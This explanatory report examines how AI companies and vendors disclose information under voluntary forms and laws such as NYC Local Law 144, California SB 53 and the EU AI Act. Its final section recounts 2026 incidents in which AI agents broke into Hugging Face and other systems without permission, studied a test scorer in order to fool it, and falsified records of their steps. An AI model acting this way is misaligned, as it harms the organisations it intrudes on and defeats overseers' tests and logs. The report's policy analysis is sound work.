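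Vendors also worried about who else would read their answers. They assumed anything they wrote to a government could become public under freedom of information laws, and the earlier form included a warning that the coalition might publish their answers. One vendor feared its answers would end up with competitors. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". These concerns weighed most on small firms without lawyers or compliance staff. Answering some questions also carries a legal risk. One question on the current form, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, is whether the vendor obtained all its training data legally and with full licences. A vendor that isn't sure has good reason not to put its doubts in a public record.

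A vendor can reasonably keep secret the instructions it gives its model and the way it has adapted the model to a task. The case for withholding test results is weaker, because competitors can learn little about how a product works from its error rate on a described set of questions. Both competitors and customers can learn how often the product fails, which the vendor may be just as keen to hide.

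Other vendors said they could not answer. Many build their products on models such as GPT-4 and have no information about the training data. Several interviewees suggested adding standard answers for the common models, since "everyone is using GPT". This would save time, but a standard answer could be no more specific than what the model's developer discloses, and OpenAI's answer about training data on the Hiroshima questionnaire was very general. Dependence on suppliers can't explain the missing performance results, because a vendor can test its finished chatbot without knowing how the underlying model was trained. Frontier developers train their own models, so they can't cite dependence on suppliers even for questions about training data.

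Finally, vendors gain little by giving more detail, because a vague answer satisfies a completeness check just as well as a specific one does. One vendor in the study reported that its chatbot's answers were right and to the point 79.5% of the time, against a target of 90%. Another claimed "high accuracy". The first answer is far more informative, but a hurried buyer may well prefer the second. In terms of Kaplow and Shavell's inequality, an admission may lose the vendor a sale, while a vague answer contains almost nothing that anyone could disprove.

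The vendors' explanations are self-reports too. A company that had never tested its product, or whose product had done badly in tests, could also claim to be protecting trade secrets. Kuehnert and colleagues do not try to infer vendors' intentions from their forms, and nine interviews can't show how much of the vagueness each reason explains. But the vendors were fairly frank about using the form to advertise, even though they could have given a more flattering explanation.

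### An assessment or an advertisement

The coalition said it wanted "evidence that the system fits our needs and is safe to implement". Several officials likewise told the researchers they wanted to know what data a vendor had used, whether the system treated women and people of colour fairly, and whether it would keep learning from the city's own records. Vendors promised to "revolutionize government operations" and provide "tireless" support. Officials wanted to use the fact sheets to assess products, while vendors used them to advertise. These purposes conflict because a buyer most needs to know when a product fails, which a seller would leave out of an advertisement.

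Not everyone fit this division. One city finance specialist did not care how a product worked as long as it solved the problem. Most of the vendors said they supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would distinguish their products from others. They may have meant it, but a vendor that publishes its error rate risks looking worse than competitors that write only "high accuracy".

Buyers could change this by assuming the worst of every vague answer, as Grossman's buyers do. A city that did so would have to rule out most of the products in the registry. It would also need staff who could tell an informative answer from an impressive one, and both vendors and officials acknowledged that agencies may lack such staff. Agencies therefore often rely on certificates such as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects its customers' data. These certificates are useful, but they do not show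 whether a chatbot gives residents the right advice.

### The form as an opening question

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the form is most useful at the start of a relationship in which the vendor goes on to disclose more. They reject the conclusion that the fact sheets have failed or that vendors act in bad faith. An official who reads that a vendor controls bias through human review, for example, can ask what the reviewers do. One agency employee described a vendor that had answered, though imperfectly, because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. In TechBetter's *New research*, Ravit Dotan, one of the study's authors, advises agencies to judge a fact sheet by whether it is informative enough to begin a conversation, and vendors to stop treating it as a brochure.

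This is plausible, since a vendor may well tell a serious customer what it would not post in a public registry. But the evidence is thin. It comes from what participants told the researchers, who did not compare the fact sheets with the same vendors' later disclosures or count how often agencies asked follow-up questions.

Relying on conversations also defeats much of the coalition's purpose. Other agencies can't read a private answer, so each has to ask again, and a small town has little leverage over a vendor with hundreds of customers. Sharma and Adler argue in *The Power of the Collective Purse* (2024) that local governments lack bargaining power only when they act alone. San José helped found the coalition because vendors had been reluctant to answer when it asked on its own.

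A customer can, however, try the product, which readers of the biological weapons forms cannot do. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend combining fact sheets with independent audits, pilot projects and system tests, and they advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on the forms alone. A city considering a chatbot could ask it 200 real questions from residents and mark the answers. The city could then challenge a specific figure much more easily than a claim of "high accuracy". If the vendor had claimed 79.5% and the chatbot got 110 right, or 55%, the city could ask what was in the vendor's test.

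Trials work well for the products in this study, such as chatbots and tools for reviewing building permits, because the products' failures are likely to appear in ordinary use. A city's trial would reveal much less about whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The researchers also suggest that governments tell one another how products have performed. The coalition's 2024 guide had already invited agencies to do this in the registry. New York's counties now have a separate platform for it. According to CAI (2026), the company that launched the platform with the counties' association, it had 85 users in 32 of the state's 62 counties by July 2026. They had completed 20 evaluations, and the platform listed 20 products, an average of one evaluation each. Vendors do not control these evaluations, so an evaluation can corroborate or contradict a fact sheet, provided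 that the county tested the product instead of relying on the vendor's answers. But with only one evaluation, a buyer can't easily tell whether a poor result was due to the product or to how the county set it up.

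## Laws that require companies to report on themselves

The Hiroshima questionnaire is voluntary, and a vendor that leaves half of a fact sheet blank usually risks only a lost sale. Since 2023, a few governments have required reports from companies that develop or use AI. A legal requirement should make a missing report more informative, because an honest company can no longer skip reporting just to save effort. But each law has to define who must report, and a company that decides it isn't covered won't report either. Outsiders usually can't tell whether it decided correctly.

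### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. They must hire an independent auditor every year to test the software for bias, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell applicants that they use it. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), no earlier law anywhere had required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

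The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If the software recommends 50% of men and 35% of women for an interview, the impact ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

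Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, it applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two banks buy the same program to score applicants. The first bases half of its decision on the score and the rest on interviews and references, so it must publish an audit. The second gives the score 30% of the weight and the interview 40%, so it doesn't have to. Applicants can't see how either bank weighs the score, and they have no formal way under the law to challenge an employer that considers itself exempt.

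The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek fines of $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, but it mostly waits for complaints. To complain, a rejected applicant would have to know that software had influenced the decision, that the law applied to it, and that the employer had posted no audit.

### 391 employers and 18 published audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a motivated job seeker would. The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, many of which had hired recent Cornell graduates, and spent up to half an hour on each. The researchers verified audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

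Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no evidence that a company complied and can't determine whether it had to. They reject the conclusion that 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because the public has no way to know whether these employers complied. The researchers list seven possible reasons for finding no evidence, and the table adds what each would mean legally.

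| Why outsiders might find nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such software | No |
| It uses the software but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law applies to its software |
| It has decided that the law doesn't apply to its software | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the software |
| It had an audit done and chose not to post it | Yes |
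| It notifies applicants by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since it must post the audit "clearly and conspicuously" |

Calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many employers should have posted an audit. If 20% of the 267 employers with jobs in the city were using software of the kind the law regulates, about 53 should have posted one, and the 14 that did would give a compliance rate of 26%. If 60% were using it, the rate would be 9%. If only those 14 were, the rate would be 100%. These figures assume that all 14 were required to post their audits, but some may not have been. One employer in the study published an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not apply to its software.

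The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and two sent audits. Another said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York City. If that is true, the law changed the company's conduct, but a job seeker could not have told the change from a failure to report.

The posted audits were also suspiciously favourable. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many products on the market, and perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken its audit down before the students began. An archived copy contains ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, although the employer may have removed the audit because it had stopped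 using the software.

An employer with a poor ratio has good reason not to post it, because rejected applicants' lawyers and the federal agency that enforces discrimination law could use it as evidence. An employer that doesn't post its ratio can be fined only if someone complains and the city agrees, and the fine for a single continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year. Job seekers are also unlikely to hold a missing audit against the employer, since Wright and colleagues doubted that most of them could have found or understood one.

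The students searched only a few months after the law took effect, when some employers may still have been looking for auditors, and their sample leans towards professional jobs. But published audits remained scarce. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they knew of as of early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits.

### What the city missed in the audits it read

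In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had examined audits posted by 32 companies and identified one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential instances. These are only possible breaches, and several may concern the same company, so the figure doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

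The companies had posted the documents, so secrecy doesn't explain this difference. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the possible breaches concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had published the results. (Their firm advises employers on such audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.) City officials had a formal workbook for these reviews but didn't use it, and they didn't consult the city's technology office, although they could have. The city had also picked the 32 from lists of companies known to have posted audits, so its review could not have detected the simplest breach, using the software without posting anything.

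Complaints were supposed to fill that gap. But when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to test it, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not study why so few people complained, set up a process to look for breaches before anyone complained, or commit to fully investigating the ones the Comptroller had flagged. The lack of evidence is a weak defence, because a city that waits for complaints and misdirects most of them would have little evidence even if many employers were breaking the law.

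Sources disagree about how much more the city could do. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller believes the department may enforce it proactively. Both may be right, because officials don't need special power to read a company's website but would need it to make an employer reveal how much weight it gives a score.

The city also relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, and a separate state audit in August 2026 raised concerns about this, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesman responded that the annual report in March had listed a record number of tools. That count doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out.

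### The Seoul pledge and rules that companies write for themselves

An employer in New York can decide whether the law applies to it, but not how to calculate an impact ratio. Frontier developers have had more freedom. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments to each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each framework was to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable, how it would test for that risk, and what it would do if a model approached that level. The companies also promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

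METR, which tests AI models and tracks these frameworks, counted 12 companies that had published one by March 2025, a month after the deadline. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was still a draft. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) were among the eight that had not. Anyone could check this part of the pledge, but no government could act against the companies that missed the deadline. The count does not show how much the pledge achieved, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they made it.

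Checking whether a company follows its framework is harder because the company sets the standard. Suppose one developer promises to stop training any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both keep training such a model, the first has broken its framework and the second may not have. A reader who judged them only by whether they kept their promises would prefer the second, though both did the same thing.

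A company can also change its framework. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it thoroughly rewrote the policy and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy also added regular reports on its models' risks and a public list of safety goals.

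Anthropic's argument may well be right, and a company that openly rewrites a promise treats its readers better than one that quietly ignores it. Some revision is necessary, since a framework from 2023 could not anticipate every later danger, and the biological weapons forms illustrate the problem with leaving questions unrevised. But the change limits what a report of full compliance can prove. If Anthropic had reported full compliance in January 2026 and again in March, both reports could have been true, even though the company had dropped its best-known commitment in between. A reader would have to compare the two versions of the policy to learn anything from the second report.

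### What California's SB 53 requires

California turned much of this voluntary practice into law with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It was the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The legislature said it acted because some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

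SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, whose combined annual revenue with their affiliates exceeds $500 million. The table summarises the reports they must make, based on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in an online archive of AI laws.

| Report | Who must make it | Who receives it, and when |
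|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public; the company must review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | The public, no later than the model's release |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses |
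| Notice of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery; if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a suitable authority such as the police, within 24 hours |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights, and the risk that a model used internally might escape oversight. The company must also "implement" and "comply with" its framework. The law does not set the thresholds or say how strong the safeguards should be, so the developer who promised to "consider appropriate measures" could write much the same in its framework. Anthropic could likewise make its February 2026 changes under SB 53, as long as it published them with a justification.

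The transparency report contains basic facts about the model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. In the example from the first section, the company that skipped its test for biological weapons could no longer legally leave the subject off its page. It would have to either lie or admit that it had no result.

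Companies may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This is useful because investigators who later suspect a company could compare the full version with the published one, much as the Soviet fleets' true logs later showed that their returns were false.

The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A company must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which means an event on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Only one category requires no actual harm, and it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and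 must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. At least at first, the developer itself judges whether the risk is materially greater. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025), lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm before passing the bill.

The 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. A developer that monitors its models poorly will discover and report fewer incidents. Like the Chinese government before the CFC-11 measurements, it may honestly believe there is little to find. The number of notices therefore doesn't show whether a company is careful or inattentive. The public won't be able to compare companies' notices anyway, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without names. Confidentiality may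 encourage companies to admit problems by making it less damaging to do so, but a journalist who learned of an incident would have no right to see whether the company had reported it.

Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review the companies' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. These public submissions resemble the shadow reports that campaigners send to human rights committees, but there is no public hearing.

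### Lies, fines and whistleblowers

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a company manages them. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. This is the ban on lying that Grossman's argument depends on, and "misleading" is broad enough to cover some omissions too. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that relies on a narrow reading of an ambiguous sentence may be safe.

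The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, depending on the violation's severity. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Suppose a company breaks its framework once. If it admits this, it risks a $1 million fine. If it falsely claims to have complied and the state finds out, it risks $2 million, half for the breach and half for the false statement. Based on fines alone, it should confess only if the chance of discovery is at least 50%. If it repeated the claim in three more reports, and a court treated each as a separate violation, the total would reach $5 million and the threshold would fall to 20%. Repeated lying therefore becomes riskier, as it should. But the fines may be too small to prevent the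 original breach. If delaying a model for a month would cost a company $50 million, it would save money by breaking its framework and paying $1 million, even if it were sure to be caught. For such a company, reputational damage and possible lawsuits probably matter more than the fine.

The state has no inspectors at these companies, so discovering violations depends heavily on employees. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. These protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Lawmakers dropped contractors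 from the bill. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower protection, which has become more useful to them because a company that breaks its own safety framework now also breaks the law.

Developers also know better than anyone else whether the law applies to them, since outsiders can usually only estimate how much computing power went into a model. This could lead to null compliance, but the leading companies' revenue and published models make it hard for them to claim an exemption. The California legislature seems to have recognised the problem. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, and to consider whether outsiders can verify that a company meets them.

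### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about a month after it took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it a "high" cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

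*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had explained in its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such ability in the model, so OpenAI believed the safeguards weren't required.

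Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had campaigned for SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model had already led international rankings for completing tasks alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

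Whether OpenAI broke the law depends largely on what a sentence in its own framework means. The law's text makes an exception for statements made in good faith, but not for failures to comply with the framework. A court could therefore find that OpenAI broke the law even though it honestly believed it had complied. If courts accept any plausible reading a company offers, developers will have a reason to write vague frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible breach "especially embarrassing" because a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed.

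The watchdog based its allegation on documents that OpenAI had published rather than on a leak. It compared the framework with the report on the model and noticed that they appeared to conflict. Compulsory reports can be useful in this way even when they are incomplete, provided that someone reads them. However, the comparison would not have revealed a conflict if OpenAI had falsely claimed to have applied the safeguards.

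The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty appears to have become public by late November. The office has since acted against OpenAI over other events. At the end of September it subpoenaed the company as part of an inquiry into that year's security incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and on 16 November it sued. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. These remain allegations. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over internal records that no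 published report contains, so the prospect of one gives a company some reason to be truthful even without an inspection body.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, after one of those incidents, it said the law should go further, according to Fortune (2026). An expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. Safety and competition are both possible motives, and a company that already publishes long safety reports has something to gain when its rivals must do the same.

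### The EU's power to demand answers

The European Union has given its regulator more ways to check what companies report. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

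A code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. It includes a standard form for documenting a model's training data, computing power, energy use and other details. Companies that follow the safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a framework and, for each of the most capable models, a report on its risks. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if no one is hurt. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

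The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information and documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a fine of up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation.

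The Act allows such fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, even if the company was merely negligent. Under most of the schemes in earlier sections, a developer could be vague without saying anything false, for example by writing in a public report that it "tests its models thoroughly". Under the Act, the AI Office can ask which tests the developer ran on a named model, when, and with what results, and can request the records. A vague reply would risk a fine. The AI Office can also run its own tests and compare the results with the company's, which makes the company's answer a full declaration, backed by verification.

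How truthfully companies answer will depend partly on whether the Commission fines admitted breaches less than hidden ones. The Act requires the Commission to consider a breach's gravity and duration when setting fines, which leaves room for leniency toward companies that admit breaches.

Before August 2026, the Commission needed companies' consent to get access to their models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Mythos model. A Commission spokesman said the Commission would make sure to get access, if necessary, once its powers took effect. The approaching deadline may have encouraged cooperation. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe.

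The Commission's first reported use of the new powers came within the month, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 26 August 2026). It asked the companies about their safety and security measures and how they train their models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients. She said some developers had not received one because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

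That is a sensible way to save work, but it may put the best-connected developers under less pressure to be accurate. The specific fine for a wrong answer applies to formal requests, so a company that gave the same wrong answer informally might not face it. The AI Office also has limited capacity to check what it receives. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, just over one for each company that received a request.

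Outsiders see less of this process than of California's. In California, anyone can read a developer's framework and its reports on its models, and the Midas Project relied only on these documents for its complaint. EU officials can ask far more searching questions, but the answers are mostly confidential, and because the recipients aren't named, the public can't tell which companies failed to reply. To know whether a company complies, Europeans will have to trust the AI Office to read the answers carefully. New York City's officials also had the relevant documents, but apparently missed most of the problems in them.

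### New York State and Illinois

Other American states are adding their own requirements. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own safety frameworks, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the bill passed. An audit can reveal a skipped test that a company would leave out of its own report. But if the company chooses the auditor and decides what to publish, it may pay for an audit and keep the results private, as some New York employers reportedly did.

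## How AI developers disclosed the security incidents of 2026

California's and the EU's rules on incidents work only if a company notices that something has gone wrong and reports it. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. All four companies eventually acknowledged it, some much sooner than others.

The two best-documented cases involve OpenAI. In June, one of its agents broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

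| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told the victim or a government | When the public learned | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July | The victim |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
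| Three breaches (Anthropic) | From April | Not established | Not established | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta's breach | Not established | Not established | Not established | 5 August | Meta |
| Google's breach | May | Not established | Not established | September | A press report |

The date a company discovered an incident matters most for judging its candour, and often only the company knows that date. Google's breach took place in May, and Google confirmed it in September. These dates don't show whether Google discovered the breach only in September, which would mean its monitoring was poor, or knew in May and kept quiet for about four months.

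### A victim that spoke first

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an attacker had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried that the attacker might have reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that it did not yet suspect its own agents. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, and the next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved.

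In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) compiles a timeline from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August. According to this timeline, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) dates OpenAI's public admission to 21 July.

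OpenAI admitted its role quickly, a day after finding the evidence, but it had little chance of hiding it. Hugging Face had told OpenAI on 20 July that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in Hugging Face's own investigation, so it might well have identified OpenAI without help. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, discovery was close to certain, and a company that cared only about its own interests would have confessed as quickly as an honest one. The admission is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a victim noticed nothing.

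OpenAI's detection of the incident was less impressive than its disclosure. The alert on 19 July was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not by the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have learned of its role from Hugging Face.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. Staff opened a security incident on 5 July after agents overloaded an internal server. OpenAI paused several evaluations, then approved a restart on 7 July, four days before the break-in. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It first described these events publicly in August. A reporting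 deadline that starts when a company discovers harm to someone else would not have made OpenAI disclose them sooner.

### Accounts that changed

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged questions about the breach at a press event on 23 July and said the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. The report appeared five weeks after the admission.

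OpenAI's account changed in the meantime. The Record found that Hugging Face's description of how the attacker got in differed materially from OpenAI's first version, and the August report includes the route Hugging Face described. In an update covered by The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026), OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on four other services. In the conference talk, OpenAI said an agent discovered on 8 May that it could leave files on an internal server, but the technical report lists such a file on 20 April.

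These changes are not by themselves signs of bad faith. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) traces similar revisions by Hugging Face, the victim. In its first notice, the company mentioned limited internal datasets and credentials and said it was still assessing the effect on customers. It published findings about customer content 11 days later, then corrected the length of the attack and its description of the datasets. If readers hold every early error against a company, companies will learn to delay disclosure until they are sure, and delay was the problem in Australia.

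Forlini notes that the final report omits the instructions that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents and the examples of the agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at the conference. OpenAI did not respond when she asked about the instructions.

### What METR's investigators could check

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. The table compares the two reports.

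| Question | OpenAI's report | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | To find or steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test | Mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it |
| Did they falsify records of what they had done? | They tried, but no attempt OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see | About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified steps, all of them small in scale |
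| When did OpenAI know? | It had an alert on 19 July and evidence on 20 July | Outside the investigation's scope |
| Was the behaviour part of a wider pattern? | It arose in "an outlier scenario" | Outside the investigation's scope |
| Are OpenAI's remedies adequate? | It describes a long list of improvements | Outside the investigation's scope |

The difference over motive matters. METR found that within hours of making contact with one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. They then attacked Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. Studying an examiner in order to deceive it is more worrying than ordinary cheating such as stealing answers, because developers rely on tests to control these systems. OpenAI's report also describes attempts to deceive the automated grader, so OpenAI did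 not hide this behaviour, but someone who read only that report would get the milder explanation for the attack.

The two statements about falsified records may refer to different logs. Neither report resolves this, because METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

METR had far more access than any outsider had in earlier cases of AI reporting. It read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. It also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. On the first two visits it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR objected that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set.

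The investigators then tested whether the new set was complete. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From the results, they estimated that the transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages, although some transcripts were missing pieces. This is a good test for omissions, and few readers of self-reports can run one like it. But because both sets of records came from OpenAI, the test would reveal careless gaps but not the deliberate removal of an agent's messages together with its transcript. METR reports no sign of such removal.

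Other limits came from the terms of the investigation. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could not question the model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had shut it down, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise.

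The three investigators could not read all the text in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work, suspected that it described other agents' conduct too charitably, and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the work. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing. Any investigator that needs a company's invitation would find that worry hard to avoid. Two critics quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, say that, as far as they know, the only outsiders to examine the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and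 testimony, like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

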